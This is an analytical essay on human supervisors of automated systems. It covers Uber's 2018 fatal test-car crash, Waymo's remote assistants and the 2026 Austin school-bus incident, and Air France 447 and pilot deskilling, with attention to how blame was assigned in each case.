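A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez's face. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked there 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. She looked down again about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. The police report put that last interval at half a second, according to *Arizona Uber Driver Was Streaming ‘The Voice’ on Hulu* (Sperling, 2018).

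The safety driver's phone account streamed a television show from 9:16 to 9:59 that evening, which covered the whole trip. She told investigators that her phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said instead at her sentencing in 2023 that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee.

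No trial settled which account was true. She would be less to blame if she was reading her employer's messages than if she was watching television, but in both accounts she was looking away from the road.

### What the NTSB concluded

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the car's operation because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, overseeing operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, in which people watch a machine less closely than they should, typically because it seldom fails. The other contributing factors were that Herzberg crossed away from a crosswalk with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and that Arizona's transport department supervised testing weakly.

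Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car. One watched the road, ready to take over, while the other sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then introduced the tablet and gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The tablet made logging simpler, but the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody else was in the car to spot a hazard or notice the operator using a phone.

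Uber could have checked on lone operators, because the cameras were already recording them. Supervisors rarely reviewed the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible breach. They still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had a clean record and a performance award from the last quarter of 2017.

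Some employees apparently saw the danger. In *Death By Uber 1*, human factors specialist Marc Green cites a 2022 *Wired* article by Lauren Smiley for the claim that a supervisor had urged Uber to bring back the second person. According to Green, cars with one occupant were often returning with damage, and the crash came only days after the warning. The NTSB report does not include this episode, so it is weaker evidence than the staffing and video records.

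### Why watching gets worse

The psychologist Norman Mackworth began studying sustained attention in the 1940s, when radar operators were missing faint signals towards the end of long watches. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a blank dial one step each second and occasionally jumped two steps. People pressed a key whenever they saw a double jump. The task got no harder over the two-hour session, but they missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour than during it, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

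Green's *Death By Uber 3* gives 25 to 30 minutes as a common estimate of how long it takes for a driver's attention to start falling. It also cites a simulator study by Missy Cummings in which the average driver on a dull four-lane road began to lose attention after 20 minutes, and some did so after eight. Vasquez had been on public roads for about 39 minutes when the crash happened.

The psychologist Peter Hancock has objected that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of the laboratory, where experimenters impose an artificial watch on people with no reason to care about it. The review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* accepts the warning but cites studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring in which people's ability to detect critical events also fell over time. Hancock's point may even apply to Uber's test car, since a safety driver's watch is also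 an artificial task imposed by someone else.

Rarity makes matters worse. Signal detection theory, which describes how people decide whether an uncertain signal is real, explains part of the reason. Suppose that a share p of the moments on watch contain a real hazard, that a false alarm costs F, and that a missed hazard costs M. The watcher keeps the expected cost lowest by reacting only when

(likelihood of the evidence if there is a hazard) / (likelihood if there is none) > [(1 − p) / p] × (F / M)

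The first factor on the right is 9 if one moment in ten is dangerous, and 999 if one in a thousand is. Someone who expects hazards to be rare therefore needs stronger evidence before reacting, and misses more of the faint ones. Because a death is so much worse than a needless stop, M should lower the threshold again. But people judge p largely from experience, and a watcher who has never seen the machine fail may come to treat p as zero.

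Green describes a simulator experiment by Fu and colleagues in which people supervised an automated car. When the car missed some of the pedestrians who stepped in front of it, the supervisors stayed alert and braked in time. When it stopped for every pedestrian until a single failure at the end, most of the cars hit that pedestrian. The NTSB similarly concluded from older research that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom fail. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times.

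Recent research suggests that supervising a car also changes how people respond to the hazards they notice. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most participants responded early to hazards when they drove themselves, but tended to wait and react when they supervised a car that steered and controlled its speed. Lighting also affected when they first noticed a hazard, particularly a pedestrian approaching from the left, as Herzberg did. The participants knew they were in a simulator, and the paper recommends repeating the work on real roads.

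These findings mostly concern people who are trying to watch. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* distinguishes giving up on a supervisory task from becoming less vigilant at it, and links each to a different pattern of eye movement. The distinction matters for Vasquez because her show started at 9:16, about three minutes before the car reached a public road. A decline in attention during the drive cannot explain a choice she made before it began, but complacency built up over 73 uneventful laps might.

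### One prosecution

Uber settled with Herzberg's family within 11 days of the crash. Fortune (2018) pointed out that the settlement avoided a civil suit that could have set a precedent on who is liable for a self-driving car.

The criminal case first went to a prosecutor in another county, because the local office had worked with Uber before. In a March 2019 letter, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons beyond a thorough review of the evidence. She also thought the widely seen video of the collision probably misrepresented what had happened, and recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. The case then went back to the local prosecutors, who charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*).

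Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The offence was an "undesignated" felony, which a court could reduce to a misdemeanor if she completed probation. NHPR reported that the prosecutor told the judge, "The defendant had one job and one job only." Her lawyer asked for six months of unsupervised probation. He argued that Uber should share the blame because putting her in the car without a second employee made a crash inevitable.

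Endangerment concerns the risk a person creates, so the plea did not establish that an attentive operator would have saved Herzberg. Because of the settlement, no civil court decided whether Uber had been negligent. Federal law also bars the NTSB's accident reports from evidence in suits for damages, so a claimant could not have relied on the agency's findings.

### Could an attentive operator have stopped the car?

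The case for negligence depends partly on what a careful driver could have done. The NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have seen Herzberg until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 243 feet before impact. It calculated that such a driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Measured from when the sensors first detected her, the driver had 3.5 seconds to brake fully.

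The first of these limits looks cautious. At 0.92 g the car needed about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph, which left about 173 of the 243 feet, or about 2.6 seconds, before braking had to begin. In a simulator experiment by Merat and Jamson that Green describes, people driving the car themselves took about 0.9 seconds to respond to a vehicle entering from the left, while people supervising an automated car took about 2.4 seconds. With those reaction times, an ordinary driver would have stopped comfortably, but a supervisor would have missed the NTSB's limit by half a second and barely met the more generous one.

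It is also uncertain how soon anyone would have noticed Herzberg. In a police test under the same lighting, an officer could see a colleague with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but was driving at 5 mph and looking for her. Herzberg appears on the car's video only about two seconds before impact, although investigators who visited the road at night could see much further than the camera had. Green concludes that many normal drivers would have failed to avoid her and that a supervisor would have done worse, but concedes that the odds would have been better if Vasquez had been looking at the road.

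The NTSB wrote that an attentive operator would "likely" have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. This seems right, mainly because even an operator who braked too late to stop would have hit Herzberg more slowly. Vasquez left herself about one second to react, and she did not brake until 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### Negligence in a badly designed job

The facts about her conduct support the first reading, that Vasquez was negligent. Uber's rules banned phone use at the wheel, and Arizona law forbids drivers to watch television. She had completed at least three weeks of training, and the NTSB ruled out fatigue. Where she looked mattered most, and there she met the usual conditions for blame, control and knowledge. Watching the road would not have put her at odds with Uber, because its procedures required it. Her fault was smaller if, as her lawyers said, the distraction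 came from her employer. Even then, it is hard to excuse her going 26.5 seconds without looking up, the longest such stretch of the trip.

The second reading is that Uber built a job whose failure was predictable, given what the company knew and how much time it had. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. It had caught 18 operators on their phones, and research on monitoring had existed for decades. Yet it relied mainly on one person's attention in an emergency, and it had no safety division or dedicated safety manager to question that decision. In a statement attached to the report, NTSB vice chairman Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable."

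Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the NTSB contradicted itself by explaining at length why people cannot do this job and then naming the operator as the probable cause. He suspects that investigators use "probable cause" for whatever happened last before a crash, which will nearly always be something the operator did. His criticism of the label is fair, because a reader who sees only the one-sentence finding will think that Vasquez mattered most, even though the NTSB disclaims any judgement of fault.

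Green goes further and calls her behaviour inevitable, which the evidence does not show. Experiments show that supervisors' attention drifts and that they respond slowly, but not that every supervisor would start a television show before setting off. Nobody knows how many of Uber's other operators did something similar, because the company seldom checked.

A failure can be predictable across a workforce without being inevitable for any one worker. Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. If each had worked one shift a day, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a long lapse per shift (an invented rate), the company should have expected a lapse about every four days. Uber could have planned for this without knowing that Vasquez would be the operator who lapsed. Vasquez, by contrast, could control only her own behaviour, and most operators in this example get through the day without a lapse.

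Herzberg would probably have lived, or been hit at a much lower speed, if Vasquez had watched the road instead of her phone or if Uber had left Volvo's braking system on. A second operator might well have saved her too. Since the crash happened only because all of these safeguards were missing, neither Vasquez nor Uber can use the other's failure as an excuse, and her share of the blame does not reduce the company's.

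The consequences were spread much less evenly. MIT Technology Review's *When algorithms mess up, the nearest human gets the blame* (2019) applied Elish's idea of the moral crumple zone to the case and observed that headlines shifted their focus from Uber to the distracted driver within days. Vasquez fits the idea only in part, because she had real control and misused it. But an attentive operator who reacted half a second too late would have been in the same position, with an alarm that sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

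When Uber returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. A new camera system sounded a chime whenever the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. One lap before the crash, Vasquez had looked away for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. The new system would have sounded a chime then, more than 23 minutes before the crash.

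## Remote assistants for driverless taxis, Austin 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel. When the software encounters something ambiguous, it can send a question to a worker in an office, perhaps in another country, who answers and moves on to a different car. Unlike a safety driver, the worker does not constantly watch the road, ready to brake. In this arrangement, called remote assistance, the worker gives advice or information but does not steer, whereas in teleoperation a person at a distance controls the vehicle directly.

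On 12 January 2026 a remote assistant gave a wrong answer to one of these questions, and a Waymo in Austin, Texas, drove past a school bus that was picking up children. Nobody was hurt.

### Six vehicles pass a bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account, based partly on video. At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the bus stopped in the right westbound lane of East Oltorf Street, which has no central divider. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. The unoccupied Waymo approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

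The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle went by, this time in the lane to the Waymo's right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

The NTSB has not determined a cause. Its preliminary account does not describe what the agent was looking at or how long the answer took.

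### What one word decided

Chiodo and colleagues would call the prompt a real query, assuming that "Yes" would have kept the car where it was. The agent therefore had more influence than the bank clerk who can only sign a refusal, but only by supplying a single fact. The software determined whether to send a question, when to send it and how to word it. It then treated the answer as enough reason to go, and carried out the manoeuvre.

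The car also supplied the agent's view of the scene. According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), agents see live feeds from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what its software perceives. They can rewind the feeds, but can review only what the car has recorded.

The prompt's wording may also have mattered, because it combined two questions. "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, or that it was a school bus with its signals off. The prompt did not mention the stop arms or ask whether children were crossing. An agent who thinks of the task as labelling an object may pay less attention to what the car will do with the label.

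The car acted on this agent's answer, so the agent did more than relay a machine's decision. But no person, including the agent, chose to pass a stopped school bus. The agent gave the software false information, and the software used it to determine that the car should pass.

### Seventy people on duty

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to seven companies in February 2026 to ask how their remote assistance worked. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from the driverless-truck company Aurora. Waymo's reply, published with the others, came from Ryan McNamara, its global head of operations.

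McNamara wrote that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars that makes over 400,000 paid trips a week. About half the agents are in the Philippines, and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. Software assigns each request to an available agent certified for that type of task, and agents do not watch particular cars. Requests range from checking that a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The exchange typically lasts a few seconds, and the agent then returns to a common pool.

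A US-based team handles collisions and other emergencies. The NTSB found that after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Novi called 911 and later gave the car directions to the curb. But remote help has limits in an emergency. When a Waymo blocked an ambulance after a shooting in Austin, a police officer moved the car, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

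The seven companies give their remote workers different powers. The delays below come from the companies' letters and from follow-up answers in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

| Company | Location of remote workers | What they may do | One-way delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Give information or advice | Not given |
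| May Mobility | Michigan | Approve the car's proposal or suggest another | 100–140; at worst 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | Approve the car's plan or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | United States | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Answer questions, choose a lane or propose a path | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
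| Zoox | United States | Assess the scene or suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but the company had never used it outside training.

None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars ask for help. Waymo called the figure a trade secret and said it was not material to judging the system, partly because the software resolves most requests before an agent answers. The rate can't be worked out from the staffing figure alone. If each request took an agent 15 seconds and agents were busy half the time (both invented figures), 70 people could handle 8,400 requests an hour, or about 1.4 million a week. Waymo's cars drive more than 4 million miles a week, so that would be roughly one request every three miles. The real rate could be far lower.

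Frequent requests would not necessarily make the cars unsafe. *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous* (Miller, 2026) defends the practice as a partnership between people and automated vehicles that the industry should discuss openly. The number of requests still matters for judging the agents' work, because one wrong answer in 10,000 amounts, on average, to one error every 100 days at 100 requests a day, but 20 errors a day at 200,000.

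Waymo measures its agents on correctness and handling time. It instantly decertifies an agent who makes a mistake and requires retraining before the agent can take live requests again. Agents have to be both accurate and fast, and when the two conflict, they have to guess which the company prefers. Other companies described a gentler approach to errors. Aurora investigates what caused an error and may change its tools. May Mobility recreates the event in simulation and counsels the worker, but it dismisses people whose errors persist or are severe enough.

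### Whether the car can reject a wrong answer

In a letter written five weeks after the Austin incident, McNamara maintained that the software is always in charge of the driving and can reject an agent's suggestions. Every other company told Markey much the same. Markey's office replied that the Austin incident "casts doubt on this assurance", since the car followed the wrong answer.

The assurance is more convincing for some kinds of advice than for others. If an agent proposes a path and a cyclist is about to enter it, the car's sensors can detect the cyclist and the software can wait, as happens in one of Waymo's own videos. But when an agent answers a prompt about a bus's signals, the software may not have been able to establish the answer itself, and so may have little basis for rejecting it. McNamara adds that the software sometimes requests context even when it could confidently proceed,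 and in those cases it would have more evidence to check the answer against.

How much weight an answer deserves depends on what the software already had. Let p be the probability, on the car's own evidence, that the signals are active. Let m be the chance that an agent says "No" when they are active, and s the chance that an agent says "No" when they are not. By Bayes' rule, after a "No":

probability that the signals are active = pm / [pm + (1 − p)s]

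Suppose agents are right 98% of the time whether or not the signals are active, so that m is 0.02 and s is 0.98. If the car's evidence made active signals 50% likely, a "No" reduces that probability to 2%. If the evidence made them 90% likely, the same "No" reduces it only to about 16%, which is far too high for driving past a bus that is loading children when the alternative is a short wait. A second agent who independently answered "No" would reduce it to about 0.4%.

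These figures are invented, and Waymo has not published the car's own estimate on 12 January. But they show that the car's power to reject advice protects people only if its software keeps using its own evidence after the answer arrives. The software should also require more support for a "No" than for a "Yes", because a mistaken "Yes" only causes a delay.

### Whether delay explains the error

Markey's office asked whether the agent had seen outdated information because of a slow connection. The office cites a 2019 simulator study by Stefan Neumeier and colleagues, in which 28 people drove remotely and did worse once the delay reached about 300 milliseconds. A car travelling at 35 mph covers about 15 feet in that time, so a remote driver would be steering from an outdated view of the car's position.

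An ordinary video lag cannot explain the agent's error in Austin. The Waymo was standing still. The bus had its signals on when the car stopped, and its stop arms were still out when the car drove past. A picture delayed by 150 milliseconds, the median for Waymo's US centres, would have shown the same scene, and so would one delayed by several seconds. Old images could explain the agent's answer only if they showed the bus before it put out its stop arms, perhaps because the video had frozen or the agent had rewound it too far.

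The office also asked whether the agent held a US driving licence. Waymo requires all its agents to hold a driving licence, but those in the Philippines do not need a US one. This agent was in Michigan and so probably had a US licence. Both concerns may be reasonable in general, but neither fits this incident well.

Other explanations fit better, though none has direct evidence. The agent may have misread the double question or answered in a hurry. Flashing lights can look dark in a single frame, although a stop arm does not flash. Four vehicles had driven past the bus before the answer came, and an agent who saw them might have wrongly inferred that traffic was free to move.

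### What experiments say about distant helpers

Remote assistance is too new for much research on the job itself, so the evidence comes mostly from related tasks. One difficulty is understanding a scene from video. In a 2021 study, Mutzenich and colleagues showed ten people eight clips of driving and asked them, when each clip stopped, what was happening and what could happen next. Their answers alternated between describing the scene and predicting what would follow. A person at the roadside does this with the help of sound, a wide view and a memory of the last minute, but a remote assistant may have to do it from a screen, with a prompt that draws attention to one object.

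Another difficulty is that remote assistants enter a situation without having watched it develop. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds, then had them reconstruct the final moment by placing cars on a plan of the road. People placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, with little further gain beyond 7 to 12 seconds. Their judgement of the other cars' speeds was still improving at 20 seconds.

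Waymo says its agents typically reply within seconds. The experiment suggests that this may be enough time to take in the layout of a street but not to judge how everything on it is moving. That limit would matter a good deal for an agent proposing a path through traffic. The short time is a weaker excuse for the answer in Austin, because whether a stationary bus has its stop arms out is a question about layout. The participants also had to remember the whole scene, whereas a remote assistant can keep looking at it.

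Research on drones addresses how many vehicles one person can serve. A standard formula in robotics starts from the time a vehicle can run unattended, NT, and the time the operator needs for each interaction, IT:

number of vehicles per operator = NT / IT + 1

If a vehicle runs for ten minutes between requests and each request takes 20 seconds, one operator can serve 31 vehicles. This assumes that operators switch between vehicles instantly. If reorientation and queuing add 40 seconds to each request, the number falls to 11. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), Cummings and Mitchell found that including such waiting times cut the predicted number by up to 67%. The biggest cause was operators losing track of the situation and failing to notice that a vehicle needed them. Even in a highly automated system where the operator handled only exceptions,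 the predicted number fell by 36%.

Waymo's pool avoids this problem because each agent handles one request at a time and software detects when a car needs help. Agents also avoid the long, uneventful watches that wore down attention in the vigilance experiments. However, the agent who answers a request may know nothing about what the car did a minute earlier, and will have moved on before the consequences appear. An agent who watched five cars continuously would know more about each, but might miss the one in trouble while attending to the others.

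### A recall for a different fault

The January incident was one of many involving Waymo cars and school buses, and software was at fault in the earlier ones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a feature meant to stop its cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus, wrongly concluded that they were in its way, and drove on. The report does not mention remote assistants.

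The Austin school district recorded 19 violations that autumn and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off. Topka, who directs the defects office at the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, asked whether the company had complied. Axios reported in *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that Waymo declined the district's request and said its updated software outperformed human drivers in these situations. Waymo said it had installed the update on all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It filed the recall on 10 December.

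The safety engineer Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, disputes Waymo's comparison with human drivers. He estimates that Waymo's record on school buses was perhaps ten times worse than theirs, and says a person who broke the law this way dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. His estimate is a back-of-the-envelope calculation, but to support its claim, Waymo would also need to publish how often its cars met a stopped school bus, a count NHTSA has asked it for.

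The incidents continued after the update, including the one on 12 January. The NTSB later began investigating another Austin incident, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 cars to assess whether the remedy had worked and what had caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete.

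NHTSA has withheld the total, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so "most" could mean a handful of cases or a great many. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Waymo's statement and NHTSA's can both be true, because a citation requires someone to detect the violation. Koopman points out that most of the early reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

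The recall removed one way for a car to pass a stopped bus, but it did not address cases where a remote agent gives the car a wrong answer. Violation counts that combine the two causes cannot show which one remains. The NTSB's final report may help, but the agency had not announced a probable cause by early December 2026. Koopman expected the full investigation to take 12 to 24 months, and its recommendations will not be binding.

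In March a headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet presented the incident as human error determined by the NTSB. The agent did make an error, but the investigators had not yet determined the cause of the incident. The headline turned attention to the person with the smallest part in designing the exchange, as Elish's account of the moral crumple zone would predict.

### Who answers in Britain and in the United States

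Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns responsibility to companies before a car goes into service. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically its manufacturer or software developer, which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. A vehicle that travels with no responsible person on board also needs a licensed operator. The operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during the journey, which would include running remote assistance. One company can hold both roles.

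The Act treats an authorised vehicle's action as a traffic infraction by the vehicle if it would have been an offence by a human driver. The regulator can then fine the company or order it to change its practices. A separate 2018 law makes the insurer compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

Under the Act, a vehicle is travelling autonomously if its own equipment controls its motion and nobody is monitoring it with a view to intervening immediately in the driving. A test car with a safety driver such as Rafaela Vasquez would fail the second condition. A car whose remote assistants only answer prompts could meet both, and the assistants would then not be its drivers. The Act contains no special offence for an assistant who gives a wrong answer, but it does not exempt assistants from the general criminal law.

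The British system is still largely untested. In June 2025 the government said it expected to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027. Much of what a licensed operator must do depends on regulations. The Act doesn't specify, for example, how many cars one assistant may serve.

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance, as Markey's office points out, and state rules vary. In enforcing traffic law, Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, so a citation for passing a school bus goes to Waymo, not the agent in Michigan. Britain largely agrees on this point. A Texas law passed in 2025 also requires companies to obtain state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles, which brings Texas closer to the British approach.

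Britain and the United States differ over what a company must reveal. The British Act makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold required information, and the manager nominated to answer for that information can also be prosecuted. Senator Markey's letters were only requests, so the companies could decline to say how often their cars needed help. NHTSA can seek large fines from a company that fails to answer its questions.

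NHTSA's main remedy is the recall, which corrects defects in vehicles and equipment. A remote assistant's wrong answer does not clearly count as a defect. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) defined Waymo's system broadly, to include related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to its operation. The agency asked what criteria the software or a remote assistant used to decide whether a car could pass a stopped school bus, and how Waymo changed the assistants' interface. It sent the request on 3 December 2025, nearly six weeks before the agent in Novi answered "No".

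## Pilots and doctors who lose the skills they are meant to fall back on

Airline pilots and hospital doctors have far more power over a machine's output than a bank clerk or a remote assistant. They train for years, see the situation for themselves, and have recognised authority to reject the output. But they must be able to do the task without the machine to use that authority well, and that ability can fade while the machine does the task for them.

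### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem mainly in industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. A designer who considers operators unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. The operators watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over from a machine requires practice. Experienced operators adjust a process with a few well-timed actions, while beginners overshoot and correct, so the output swings around its target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so a skilled operator who has only been watching may have become a beginner again. Operators also need to know how the process behaves, and people recall such knowledge quickly only if they use it often. They must also know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people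 who ran plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour early to find this out.

When a machine fails, something is usually wrong with the process too, and the operator has to do unusual things under pressure. Bainbridge concluded that the operator therefore needs more skill than average. She doubted that classroom teaching could provide it, because people forget theory that they never apply. She also passed on a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on staff who had once run them by hand, and that their successors would never have had that practice.

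Bainbridge recommended letting operators control the process by hand for a short time each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that was impossible. But a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice with real failures. A deployer that cuts training because it has bought a more reliable machine is doing the opposite of what she recommended.

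### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board and crashed into the Atlantic early the next morning. France's air accident investigators, the BEA, reconstructed the flight in their *Final Report* (2012) from recorders that search teams recovered from the seabed nearly two years after the crash.

The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at 35,000 feet, and the captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The automatic thrust control then disconnected. The co-pilot on the right said he had the controls and pulled the nose up from about 2.5 degrees, its angle in level cruise, to 11 degrees within about ten seconds.

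The aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute and lost speed. The other co-pilot had noticed that their speed readings were gone. He several times told his colleague, who was flying, to descend, but his colleague only reduced the climb. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, an alarm began repeating the word "stall" and continued for 54 seconds.

In a stall, a wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. A pilot recovers by lowering the nose. The pilot at the controls applied full thrust and kept pulling up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and then began to fall. When the captain returned, a little over a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, it was descending at about 10,000 feet a minute. It hit the water at 2:14:28. None of the three pilots had said aloud that the aircraft was in a stall.

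The original fault was brief, with the speed on the left-hand display wrong for 29 seconds and the one on the right for 61 seconds at most. But the cockpit systems did little to help the pilots understand it. The computers detected that the speeds disagreed but did not display a message about it. They also switched to a mode called alternate law, in which they no longer prevented the pilots from stalling the aircraft.

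The stall alarm became misleading. The computers ignored the angle of the wing whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, so the alarm went silent in the deepest part of the stall. When the flying pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the alarm started again. At least twice he responded by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the alarm.

### A skill lost or never learned

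The crew's recent flying shows how little practice long-haul work can provide. The BEA recorded these figures:

| Pilot | Total flying hours | Hours in the previous six months | Landings in the previous six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain, aged 58 | 10,988 | 346 | 18 |
| Monitoring co-pilot, aged 37 | 6,547 | 204 | 9 |
| Flying co-pilot, aged 32 | 2,936 | 368 | 16 |

Each pilot had made roughly one landing for every 20 hours in the air, which gave them some manual flying. According to the BEA, normal operations involved no manual flying at cruising altitude, and training did not make up for the lack of practice.

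Both co-pilots had practised responding to unreliable airspeed readings in a simulator within the previous six months, but not at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at about 10,000 feet, where the margin before a stall is larger, and the co-pilots had known the alarm was coming. The investigators thought such training could not prepare a crew for being startled. They also criticised the teaching of theory. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, yet the co-pilots apparently did not realise how quickly the climb would slow the aircraft.

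Deskilling, in the strict sense, is therefore only part of the explanation. The co-pilots could not have lost high-altitude handling skills that they had never had the chance to build. Elish notes that they had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, and that other writers have suggested deskilling as a main reason they failed to recover from the stall. An internal Air France review gives this some support. It found that some long-haul pilots had poor handling skills and reported a notable loss of general aeronautical knowledge. But no test measured whether these two pilots' skills had declined.

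The BEA also found that earlier crews who lost their speed readings had often failed to apply the correct procedure and had tended to dismiss brief stall warnings as false. Those flights had stayed close to their intended paths, so Airbus, Air France and the regulators believed that the procedure controlled the risk. That so many crews made the same mistakes suggests a problem with their training and cockpit design. But the flying pilot's own inputs caused the sharp and sustained climb, which was a much worse response than those of the earlier crews.

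### How the pilots took the blame

The BEA's stated purpose was to improve safety, not to apportion blame. Its explanations included training, cockpit displays and the failure of companies and regulators to learn from earlier incidents. Elish found that American news coverage nevertheless concentrated on the pilots. CNN's story, for example, opened with their loss of "cognitive control" and mentioned only in the second half that Airbus already knew about the icing problem. Flight 447's probes were due for replacement. Air France had modified the first aircraft in its fleet on 30 May, the day before the flight took off.

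Elish contrasts this coverage with a 1986 article about the Airbus A320, an earlier model with similar computerised controls. In that article, an expert promised that the computers would protect the aircraft from "any dumb moves by the pilot". Airlines and passengers thus heard that automation would protect them from human error, but after the crash they heard that such error had overcome it.

Autopilot certification rules encourage this reading. An autopilot meets the standard if it hands over control with the specified amount of warning, whether or not the pilot can then fly the aircraft. A failed handover will usually look like the pilot's failure because certification does not cover how the pilot and autopilot work together. US regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and Elish argues that this has not changed as control has moved to software.

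The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the Air France pilots better than it fits Rafaela Vasquez, who chose to look away from the road. The pilots were trying to save the aircraft. They had some control, since their controls still worked and a correct response was available for at least the first minute, but they lacked the knowledge and practice to use it.

### The trials of Airbus and Air France

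The criminal case took nearly 17 years and changed direction several times. According to a chronology from the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026), investigating judges dismissed it in 2019, but appeal judges sent it to trial two years later. In April 2023 the trial court acquitted both companies. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reported that the court accepted they had made some errors of "imprudence" but found "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash.

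Prosecutors appealed within ten days. At the close of the second trial, Air France and Airbus disagreed about the pilots' role in the crash (Insurance Journal's *Air France, Airbus Dispute Pilot Roles in Rio-Paris Crash*, 2025). On 21 May 2026 the appeal court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum.

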